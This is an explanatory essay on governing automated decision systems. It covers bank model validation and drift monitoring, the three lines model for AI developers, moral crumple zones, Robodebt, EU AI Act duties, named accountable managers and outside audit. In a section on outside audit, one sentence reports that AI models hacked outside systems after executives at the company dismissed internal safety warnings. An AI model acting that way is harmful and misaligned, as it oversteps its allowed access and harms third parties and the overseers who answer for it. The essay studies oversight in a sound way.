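Materiality determines how much scrutiny a model gets. Under the current US approach, it combines exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output) and purpose (what the bank uses the model for). A model that decides on billions of dollars in mortgages needs a thorough review. For a minor model, the bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for growth in its use.

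Bank regulators designed this ranking mainly around risks to the bank, so a public agency would be mistaken to borrow it unchanged. A model that handles a few hundred applications from severely disabled people might account for a tiny share of the agency's budget, but an error could leave an applicant without care. The agency would need to rank its models by how much they could harm applicants.

Before a bank uses a model, validators first review its design, asking whether the theory makes sense, whether the data resemble the people the bank will lend to, and how the model compares with alternatives. They then change the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If an extra $10 of monthly income moves an applicant from the lowest risk band to the highest, the model is probably unstable. They also try extreme values to find where the model stops working. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank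 that found serious deficiencies was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until someone had fixed them. If the model could not be fixed, the bank was to reject it.

Monitoring begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data still arrive complete and correct, that nobody has altered the code without permission, and that the results remain close to those of a comparable model. They also study overrides, where staff such as loan officers reject or change the model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to record the reasons for overrides and check whether the staff's decisions turned out better. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often means the model needs repair.

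When a separate team reviews a caseworker's corrections, each one also becomes data about the model. A low override rate can reflect either a good model or inattentive staff, so the review team has to re-examine some accepted recommendations to find out which.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of borrowers in the lowest risk band will default within a year, and the bank lends to 10,000 of them. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, and the number should fall between roughly 170 and 230 if borrowers default independently. If 290 default, the validators must work out whether the model has left out something important or a recession has hit many borrowers together. Because the full result takes a year, banks also use early warning signs such as missed first payments.

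This method can miss wrongful refusals. The bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Similarly, if a family is wrongly refused benefits and does not appeal, the agency has no record of the error. The review team can find such cases only by deciding a sample of refusals again.

In the last steps, control staff report problems together with a plan for correcting them. Under the 2011 guidance, they were also to have the authority to restrict a model's use themselves. After a model is corrected, the bank runs the old and new versions in parallel and compares their outputs with actual results. If the new version does no better, it probably needs further changes before it replaces the old one.

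### A worked example of monitoring

Many banks watch for drift with the population stability index, a single number that measures how far the distribution of a model's scores has moved. The reviewer sorts applicants into bands, notes the share in each band when the bank built the model (the expected share), and compares it with the share today (the actual share). The index is the sum, over all bands, of

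(actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a band has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative, so each band adds either zero or a positive amount. An index of zero means that the shares have not changed. By custom, reviewers start to investigate at about 0.1.

Suppose the loan model originally placed 50% of applicants in the low-risk band, 30% in the medium band and 20% in the high-risk band. Today the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

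| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The index of 0.063 is well below the alert level, although the high-risk band has grown by half. If the bank refuses everyone in that band, it now turns away 3,000 of every 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000. With the medium band unchanged, the high-risk band would have to reach almost 33% of applicants before the index passed 0.1. A reviewer who looked only at the index would file the report without investigating further.

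She should therefore look at each band separately, especially any that leads to a refusal. She also needs to see the direction of the change, because the index would have been the same if the shares had moved the other way, from 40, 30 and 30% to 50, 30 and 20%, even though the applicants would have looked safer.

The next step is to find out why the shares moved. The bank may have advertised to younger customers, in which case the model could be working correctly on a new population. Or a supplier may have started sending missing incomes as zeros, which would make thousands of applicants look poorer than they are. Comparing each input's current distribution with its original one will usually distinguish between these explanations.

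Then she should repeat the calculation for particular groups. Suppose a tenth of applicants are self-employed and their shares move from 50, 30 and 20% to 20, 30 and 50%, while nothing changes for anyone else. The index is about 0.55 for self-employed applicants, which is very large, but only about 0.006 for all applicants together, because the other nine-tenths dilute the change. The bank can detect this change only if its data show which applicants are self-employed.

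An index of zero does not show that the model is right, because the formula does not measure errors. If defaults among low-risk borrowers rise from 2% to 4% while each band's share does not change, the index stays at zero. The reviewer has to compare predicted and actual defaults in each band and check a sample of refusals by hand.

The number of applicants and the choice of baseline also affect the index. A branch with only 40 applicants a month will show an index of around 0.05 on average by chance alone, whereas 0.063 is a real change at a bank with 4,000. If the bank compares each month with the one before, a slow drift may never trigger an alert, however far it goes. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to use a range of tests because every individual test has weaknesses.

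### What US regulators changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), keeps effective challenge in almost the same terms.

The revised guidance omits much of the earlier detail. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists the main differences. Banks no longer have to review each model at least once a year, and the new text sets no other interval. Boards or their delegates no longer have a specific duty to approve model policies and review them annually. For models bought from suppliers, the regulators dropped the explicit call for contingency plans in case the supplier withdraws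 the product. They also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with heavy exposure to models may still need it.

The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This spares banks from validating every spreadsheet, but it would leave a serious gap if other sectors adopted it, because simple calculations can do great harm at scale. Robodebt, which simply compared two income figures, might well have fallen outside the definition.

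The most significant change for the idea of a separate review function concerns independence. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This change is smaller than it seems, because the regulators had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They had also let developers do some validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it.

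The principle is sensible, since a separate department that approves everything protects nobody. However, outsiders can check structure much more easily than rigour. An examiner can see from an organisation chart that the validators report to the head of lending, but may have to repeat part of their review to judge whether it was rigorous. A bank that merges its validators into the development team can therefore always say that the reviews are as rigorous as before.

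The regulators also stated that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The 2011 version was also formally non-binding, but it repeatedly referred to "supervisory expectations", and banks could reasonably fear the consequences of ignoring it. Some pressure remains, because the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, and a footnote in the guidance preserves action against legal violations and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips validation therefore risks supervisory action mainly after something has gone wrong.

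### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Another footnote excludes agentic and generative AI from the guidance because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that scores loans with a conventional machine-learning model can use it. A bank that lets an AI agent read the documents and prepare the decision has to rely on its general risk management.

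These systems would be difficult to fit into the existing cycle. Outcomes analysis works best when a model produces a number, such as a 2% chance of default, that the bank can compare with actual defaults. An agent may write a summary, request a document and close a file, and each action needs its own standard of correctness. These difficulties are a reason to develop new tests. For now, the guidance for these systems is less specific than the guidance for more familiar ones.

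Bankers and their advisers interpret the exclusion differently. A commentary in American Banker, a trade newspaper, complains that it leaves banks to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. Another commentary there argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still need to govern it. Sullivan & Cromwell agree on legal grounds that banks still need to govern it, since their general duties to manage risk continue to apply.

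The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced that the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have done so. Such a request would only collect comments, so any new guidance would take longer. The exclusion was still in place on 6 August 2026, according to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026). CIMCON also reports that examiners are already asking banks of every size how they govern the excluded systems. This is plausible, but CIMCON sells software to banks and benefits if they worry about such questions.

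### The three lines model

A bank's validators are part of a wider arrangement that many companies use to manage risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the business units, which provide products and manage the risks that come with them. The second line is the risk function, which gives the business units expert help but also monitors and challenges what they do. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

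In a bank, the lending department that owns the loan model is part of the business, and the validators are part of the risk function. Internal auditors check that the model inventory is complete, that validations happen on time and that the validators are competent and free to criticise, but they do not repeat the validation. Under the 2011 guidance, an auditor who had done some of the validation could not also assess the overall framework, because she would have been judging her own work.

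The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the model. The survey left out people who had never heard of it, so the true share was probably lower. Wide use is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk.

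Critics point out that companies often reward business managers more for profit than for caution. They add that risk staff may lack the skills to challenge these managers, or may work so closely with them that they adopt the same attitudes. Risk staff may also fail to realise that they see only what the business chooses to show them. The benefits agency's review team would face this last problem if the claims department selected its sample of files, so the team should draw the sample itself.

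### Schuett's application to AI developers

In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies or medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted the three lines model, though the large companies had internal audit departments. Under his proposal, research leads and product managers would manage the risks of the systems they build, and responsibility would rise through their superiors to the executive in charge of research or product development. He advises against splitting that responsibility between executives because doing so could dilute it.

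The risk function would consist mainly of a risk management team under a chief risk officer, along with legal and compliance staff. They would help researchers with tasks such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and question whether the tests were good enough. Large companies already had risk teams, but these dealt mostly with threats to the company, such as lawsuits. Schuett would extend their work to harm to society. He would generally not give this role to existing safety or ethics teams, because they rarely see risk management as their responsibility.

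Internal auditors would interview research leads, attend development meetings, examine company policies and commission outside tests. They would report to the audit committee of the board. Large companies would have to teach their auditors about AI, while most laboratories would have to create an audit function or assign at least one person to the task.

Schuett expects three benefits. The arrangement could reveal risks that each team wrongly assumes another is managing. It could expose safety practices that look good on paper but fail in use. It could also give the board information that has not passed through the executives it supervises. Non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise depend heavily on what those executives tell them. Schuett acknowledges that these arguments rest on plausibility.

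The argument about the board seems the strongest, because it addresses a problem that better testing would not solve by itself. A laboratory's risk team might find that a new model helps users carry out cyberattacks, and the executive who wants to release it might describe the finding to the board as minor. An auditor with direct access to the board could correct that account. Schuett considers the objection that outside auditors could do the same, and replies that they often lack context, may not receive sensitive information and usually see the company only at one moment. He accepts that internal auditors in other industries have sometimes intervened too late or sided with management, which he attributes to how companies set up internal audit and whom they appoint.

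A better-informed board can still accept the risk, particularly when the company would earn the profits and other people would suffer the harm. Extra layers of review can also make the people in each layer feel less responsible. Schuett quotes a criticism by Davies and Zhivitskaya that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the benefits agency, caseworkers might read files less carefully because the review team checks the model, and the review team might leave a doubtful result alone because internal audit will look at it later. The director could then approve the system because three groups had examined it, although none had decided it was safe to use.

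## The view that named managers must answer for AI systems

After caseworkers, analysts and auditors have each checked part of a system, someone still has to decide whether the agency should use it. Supporters of this view want the agency to name that person in advance. They would choose a manager who controls the budget and can stop the deployment, and make her answer for the results.

Supporters of this view first argue that when an agency names no manager as responsible, blame tends to fall on the person who could do least about the cause. Suppose a family loses its aid because of a wrong recommendation, and a journalist asks who was responsible. The refusal carries the caseworker's name, so an investigator will reach her first. The director's part is harder to trace because it consists of decisions made months or years earlier, such as buying the system, cutting the team from 100 caseworkers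 to 25 and filing the analysts' report unread.

Control of a budget matters because most remedies cost money. A caseworker can correct one file, but only a manager with a budget can pay the supplier for a repair or hire people to process claims by hand while the system is off. A director who knows she will have to explain why a warning went unanswered also has a reason to read it.

### The moral crumple zone

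Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the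 reactor running.

The rules for certifying autopilots had a similar effect in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Elish points out that an autopilot meets certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had worked, so only the pilots could have failed.

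*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, where a hospital might blame a nurse for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice on drugs. The paper describes this as shifting responsibility to users while the technology's suppliers disclaim the harm.

Elish does not expect a crumple zone in every automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault. The harm also emerged slowly, so investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard of it. Elish studies how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

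Two experiments suggest that the tendency is not limited to a few famous accidents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that people hold the human member of a team more responsible than the AI for a joint error, even when they are that human. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. They did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible when a support system restricted which actions they could take. Overseers with fewer options therefore do not necessarily hold someone higher up responsible for the outcome, though neither experiment was about managers.

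### Robodebt as a test of the idea

Australia's Robodebt scheme allows a closer test, because several official bodies spent years establishing who did what. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it began as a pilot in April 2015 and relied heavily on income averaging, which was inaccurate and unlawful as the government used it.

A simple example shows the flaw. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. That average makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, although she truthfully reported none. About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age, and the government later settled a class action for A$1.8 billion, including refunds.

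Front-line staff had little control over any of this. Bannister reported in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that a review officer told the Royal Commission the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". Employees who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. In January 2017 the head of the Department of Human Services assured staff by email that the method of calculating debts had not changed. One of them replied that the department head was being misled, according to The Canberra Times. Donnelly, the national secretary of the public sector union, alleges in *Opinion piece by Melissa Donnelly, National Secretary Community and Public Sector Union* that managers silenced, ignored or punished staff who spoke up, but she writes as the staff's representative.

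The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) set up a taskforce to investigate breaches of the public service's code of conduct. APSC's *Insight 2* records that very senior leaders repeatedly blamed their peers, their superiors and, "most disappointingly, their junior staff". Some said they had been too busy to consider the legal and ethical risks.

The attempt largely failed, at least in the official findings. The APSC's *Statement by the Australian Public Service Commissioner* reports that the taskforce examined sixteen people, including former agency heads, and found that twelve had breached the code a total of 97 times. SBS says the taskforce's report named only two of the twelve, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Elish's comparison with the Therac-25 helps to explain why the blame moved upwards, since the harm emerged over years and investigators could read the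 emails.

Robodebt is therefore only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. It more strongly supports the case for named managers, because responsibility at the top was so diffuse. The scheme always had ministers and department heads above it, yet the APSC concluded that nobody was "singularly accountable" for its design and delivery.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) then investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of the officials, Mark Withnell for intentionally misleading another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal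 for a cabinet committee, and Serena Wilson for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either. NACC (2026) published these findings on 11 March 2026, eleven years after the pilot began.

Monash Lens explains that the NACC made no finding of corruption against Morrison because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. It objects that ministers can avoid responsibility by saying "I was not advised". Clearing a minister of corruption does not settle whether he asked enough questions, but it does show that a title alone does little to guarantee accountability. If managers answer only for what they are told, their subordinates can protect them by withholding information.

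The APSC's remedy is a duty for leaders to ask about the work they delegate. They remain accountable for that work and need to look for signs that something is wrong. Several proposals by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make such a duty easier to enforce. It recommended that managers review and respond to front-line feedback, that senior staff spend time in front-line jobs, and that officials document important decisions and the assumptions behind expected savings. It also proposed that the law allow disciplinary declarations against former agency heads, so that they could still be held accountable after leaving the job.

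### What Article 17 requires of providers

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assign responsibilities. *Article 17*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lists thirteen elements of the provider's quality management system. The last, point (m), is an accountability framework that sets out "the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for everything else on the list.

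The other twelve points cover most of a system's life. They include the strategy for complying with the Act, design and development, testing, technical standards, data management, risk management, post-market monitoring, the reporting of serious incidents, contact with authorities, record-keeping and resources. A provider must therefore assign responsibility for the technical work and also decide who deals with the regulator and who secures the staff and supplies the work needs.

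Point (m) does not require a provider to name one person for each task. It also does not require the responsible manager to control a budget, be able to withdraw the system or face consequences for failure. In Bovens's terms, it helps to identify the actor but does not create a forum. A provider might comply by assigning risk management to a committee. In a case like Robodebt, the many officials involved could then still blame each other.

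The level of detail a provider needs depends on its size. The 2026 amendments mention small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps (somewhat larger firms) as cases for proportionate treatment, but every provider must still be rigorous enough to make its systems comply. EU banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17, including point (m), by following financial law's rules on internal governance. They still need the Act's own procedures for risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incidents.

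The benefits agency only uses the system, so Article 17 binds its supplier. The agency may read the supplier's framework if the contract gives it access, but the framework will not cover who inside the agency decides to switch the system off.

### The Spanish role table

AESIA's (2025) guide to quality management describes a possible accountability framework. The guide is not binding and is meant to help providers until harmonised standards, including EN 18286 on quality management, are in place. AESIA recommends that providers write responsibilities into job descriptions as well as the quality management documents. The table below combines the guide's summary with its more detailed suggestions.

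| Task | Suggested role | In a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | Lawyer, with system designers and monitoring staff present | No separate suggestion |
| Design | Member of the design team, under technical managers | Product manager |
| Development | Project manager or team leader | Whoever fits the firm's structure |
| Testing and validation | Quality assurance or security testing team | A small team, preferably separate from the developers |
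| Technical standards | Lawyer and technical specialist | No separate suggestion |
| Data management | Chief data officer | AI system manager |
| Risk management | Chief risk officer | AI system manager |
| Post-market monitoring | Quality assurance team | A small team, preferably separate from the developers |
| Serious incidents | Quality manager | A chain of responsibility adapted to the firm's size |
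| Contact with authorities | Data protection officer or lawyer | No separate suggestion |
| Record-keeping | Compliance team | Depends on how the firm is managed |
| Resources | Human resources, with other departments | No separate suggestion |

Small firms combine roles, so the manager of the AI system can take on both data and risk, especially if she is already in charge of compliance with the whole Act. Everyone then knows whom to ask, but a person who decides how to collect the data and also judges whether the data create a risk is reviewing her own work. AESIA limits this problem by recommending separate testing teams for firms of every size, although a company of four people may struggle to find them.

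The table is more useful for dividing work than for deciding who answers for a failure. Many of the suggested roles are junior, such as a member of the design team, and no row covers the decision to release or withdraw the system. The guide is also inconsistent on risk management. Its summary assigns this to the chief data officer or the system's owner, but its detailed text assigns it to the chief risk officer. If a provider copied both passages, two people could each believe the other was in charge.

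### British banks, US agencies and AI developers

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial sector, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can take action against her personally, but they must prove that she did not take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

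In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine a former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. It found fault with his supervision of the supplier that did the work. A benefits director who bought a system from outside would be in a similar position, because they would still have a duty to supervise the supplier's work. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to reduce the regime's paperwork but keep individual responsibility.

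The Biden administration required each US federal agency to designate a chief AI officer, and the Trump administration kept the post in memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. The Trump administration describes these officers as advocates for AI. They can also waive required safeguards for a high-impact system if they justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office. An official whose job is to promote AI has a reason to grant waivers, and the memorandum sets no personal penalty for granting a bad one.

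The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids this conflict by separating four responsibilities. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, gives oversight of systemic risk to the board or a similar body. Ownership, which means managing the risk, goes to executives such as the heads of research or product. Support and monitoring go to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run the business that creates the risk, and assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit. This closely resembles the three lines model. The code is voluntary and addressed to companies, so an executive who neglects her part answers to her employer.

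The most useful parts for the benefits agency are the British statement of responsibilities, with its test of reasonable steps, and the code's separation of the person who owns a risk from the person who monitors it. A chief AI officer could help with a large collection of systems, but should not be the person who exempts them from safeguards.

### A responsibility table for the benefits agency

The US standards institute NIST's *Govern* guidance, which is now under revision, warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command limit how well an organisation can manage risk. It recommends deciding who monitors AI systems and who responds to incidents. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, adds that a route for passing problems upwards should specify triggers, named parties and response times. The agency could combine these suggestions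 as follows.

| Decision | Accountable person | Power she needs | Who questions her | Trigger and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Director of benefits | Refuse the system or pay for changes | The board | Before first use and before each major update |
| Monitoring | Head of the model review team | Draw samples from all case files and report directly to the board | The board | Monthly; serious findings go to the director within a week |
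| Individual overrides | Head of casework | Set workloads, training and targets | The director, using the review team's figures | Caseworkers give reasons the same day; a monthly sample includes accepted recommendations |
| Suspension | Director of benefits | Stop the system for some or all applicants and pay for manual work | The board | Within a week of a serious finding |
| Incident reporting | Head of legal affairs | Notify the supplier and the authorities without the director's consent | The board's audit committee | As soon as the agency identifies a serious incident |

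The table lists posts, but the agency's own document should also name each holder and her deputy and give the dates of her appointment. The APSC found that some Robodebt officials had been acting in more senior posts at critical moments, and it held that anyone who accepts the benefits of such a post accepts its full obligations. Recording the dates also lets the agency identify who was in charge at the time, even if that person has since left.

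Caseworkers still decide individual files and explain their own decisions. The head of casework answers for the conditions in which they decide, because she can reduce a workload that leaves them no time to read the files. If a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation on a day when they received 30 files, the board should question the head of casework before it questions the caseworker.

The director both approves the system and decides whether to stop it, which is a weakness because she may be slow to admit that a system she approved needs to stop. The duty supervisor's power to stop the system helps, but a pause should also begin automatically if the director has not decided within the week. She would have to give the board her reasons in writing to restart the system.

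If the review team finds the 180 wrong recommendations for applicants with irregular earnings, the head of the team sends the finding to the director, who can withdraw the system for that group alone. Each caseworker would then decide about 20 of these files a year without a recommendation. Because this would add so little work, a director who refused to do it would struggle to persuade the board that she had taken reasonable steps. She could not claim that nobody had advised her, because the finding would be dated and have her name on it.

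### When the named manager lacks control

An agency could satisfy the table on paper and still only move the moral crumple zone up to a manager. It might appoint a head of responsible AI with no budget and no authority over the claims department, then dismiss her after the first scandal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. It proposes testing that capacity through the quality of overrides, how often staff escalate problems, reports of near misses and evidence that reviewers could change outcomes.

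Managers can face similar tests. The agency could ask the director to switch the system off for a day and see whether families still receive decisions. They probably would with 100 caseworkers, but with 25 a backlog might form by the afternoon. In that case, the director could not suspend the system without delaying decisions, and the board would have to give her more staff or stop treating suspension as a safeguard.

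Even a powerful manager has limited knowledge of an AI system and limited control over it. Her position is what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and reviews overall performance but learns of harm to individuals late. She also cannot retrain a model that belongs to the supplier. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for every hidden defect, but she can be responsible for buying a system without the right to test it, or for using it after a warning.

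### When many people contributed

One person is rarely responsible for a complex failure. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it becomes hard to tell what each is responsible for. The APSC likewise attributed Robodebt to a combination of individual failings by people who had each missed a chance to intervene. Blaming one named manager could therefore be convenient but misrepresent how the failure happened.

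The objection is strongest against punishment, because a manager can owe an explanation without having caused the harm. The director can tell the board that the supplier hid a defect, that the analysts sampled too few files and that she postponed a repair to save money. The board can then pursue each cause. Without a named person, the board would first have to find out whom to ask, which the Robodebt case suggests can take a long time.

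Punishment needs evidence about each individual. The NACC, for example, examined the conduct of six people separately and reached different conclusions about them. An organisation that wants to learn from a failure should therefore ask the named manager for a full account before deciding on blame. If blame comes first, she has good reason to leave out her own part.

### When penalties make people defensive

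Heavier penalties may lead people to protect themselves instead of the applicant. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability in healthcare, observes that following a machine's recommendation looks like the legally safer choice for a clinician. The same could be true of a caseworker. If she overrides the system and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone, but if she follows a wrong recommendation, she can attribute part of the mistake to the system.

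The agency can reduce this imbalance by checking accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones. It can also reserve its most severe penalties for concealment. Both of the NACC's corruption findings concerned officials who had intentionally misled others, and penalising that gives honest managers little reason to become defensive.

Raising liability can first reduce and then increase a person's use of an AI tool. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor who earns money by using an AI tool but may be liable for its errors, and a company that decides how accurate to make the tool for different groups of patients. For the disadvantaged group, the doctor can use the tool too much when liability is low, because the payment outweighs the risk. At intermediate levels, she uses it too little. When liability is high, the company makes the tool equally accurate for both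 groups, so the doctor's legal risk falls and she overuses it again. The result depends on the model's assumptions about payment and design, but it shows that predicting how a penalty will affect the overseer requires considering how the supplier will respond.

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (September 2026), Bauer examines a different limit on penalties, the size of the contractual penalties that courts will enforce. Bauer models a seller of AI-produced expert work who promises that competent people stand ready to correct the AI. The client cannot tell whether this is true. A seller with competent overseers can prove it only by promising to pay if the work fails, a promise that a seller without them could not afford.

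Clients cannot prove every failure, so the promised payment must exceed the loss to protect them fully. If *p* is the probability of proving a failure, the payment must be at least the loss divided by *p*. With a loss of €100,000 and a 68% chance of proof, that is about €147,000. The promise is therefore too weak if a court never enforces more than the actual loss. The required payment rises if the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it share a base model, because they may then make the same mistakes and leave the failure undetected.

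Bauer's central assumption is that courts will enforce a larger penalty only if they see a legitimate interest in preserving human oversight, which they will see only if such promises already distinguish good sellers from bad. Expectations then become self-fulfilling. In the version for England, the multiple that people expect courts to enforce settles at 4 if it starts above about 1.77, and falls to 1 if it starts below. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, sellers can no longer back large promises, and the multiple can drop to 1 and may stay there even after cover returns.

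The proof assistant Lean has checked the core of the argument, so the doubts concern its premises. Bauer calibrated the inputs from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest the model depends on. He also runs a compliance firm. The model includes no caseworker or manager who might become defensive, so it provides no answer to that objection. It does suggest that penalties can be too small to be informative, as well as unfairly large.

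Bauer notes that the parties can avoid the problem by drafting a different clause that makes oversight an obligation instead of penalising its absence. The benefits agency could write such a clause into its agreement with a contractor that supplied caseworkers. The contractor would have to show every six months that the caseworkers can still decide a set of old files correctly with the system switched off.

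## The view that outside auditors must check the organisation

Caseworkers, review teams and named managers check a system run by the benefits agency, which pays them and can promote or dismiss them. The board that questions the director may have approved the system's purchase, and may not want to hear that it was a mistake. Supporters of outside audit therefore want somebody independent of the agency to examine the system and how the agency runs it.

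Their first argument is that an organisation that gains from a system has reason not to look hard for its faults. Whenever the system wrongly refuses a claim and the family does not appeal, the agency saves money. If it searches for wrongful refusals, it has to pay for the analysts' time and then pay the families what it owes them. The search can fail without anyone lying, because the director can postpone it until after the budget or fund a sample too small to reveal anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring tools, discusses this as deliberate ignorance, in which administrators who expect research to expose them to legal risk may conclude that they are better off preventing it.

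Executives may also ignore warnings raised inside an organisation. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The second argument is that the public cannot judge reviews it never sees. A family that loses its aid may hear that the agency tested the system thoroughly, but the family cannot tell from outside whether that is true. Many people do not trust such assurances. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a US poll from September 2026 in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

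There is some evidence that companies fix their systems after outsiders publish the faults. An audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++, and found that their products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up study, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini report that all three companies released new versions within seven months, and that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, misclassified about 31% and 22.5% of these women in the follow-up. With only five companies, the comparison cannot rule out that the first three would have improved anyway.

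Raji and Buolamwini did not need the companies' permission because anyone could send photographs to these products. But an outside auditor of the benefits agency needs either an invitation or a legal power to enter, because nobody outside the agency can send its system a thousand test applications.

### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

"Audit" can refer to an internal audit, an audit that the organisation buys, an inspection by a public authority or a test by uninvited outsiders. They differ in who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and who learns the result.

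| Type of audit | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The organisation, ideally through its board | Potentially all staff, records and systems | The board and senior managers |
| Audit bought by the organisation | The organisation, which also pays the fee | Whatever the contract allows | The client, and the public if a law or the contract requires publication |
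| Inspection by a public authority | The authority, under its legal mandate | Whatever the law lets it demand | The authority, and often parliament and the public |
| Test by uninvited outsiders | The testers themselves | Whatever an ordinary user can see or try | Anyone, if the testers publish |

Internal audit, the third line in the model Schuett describes, has the best access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that internal auditors follow a system throughout its development and produce documents at each stage, which together form the audit report. These auditors can study design decisions and training data and object before release, whereas outside auditors often arrive only after a system has begun to affect people. However, internal auditors are employees, and the public rarely sees what they write.

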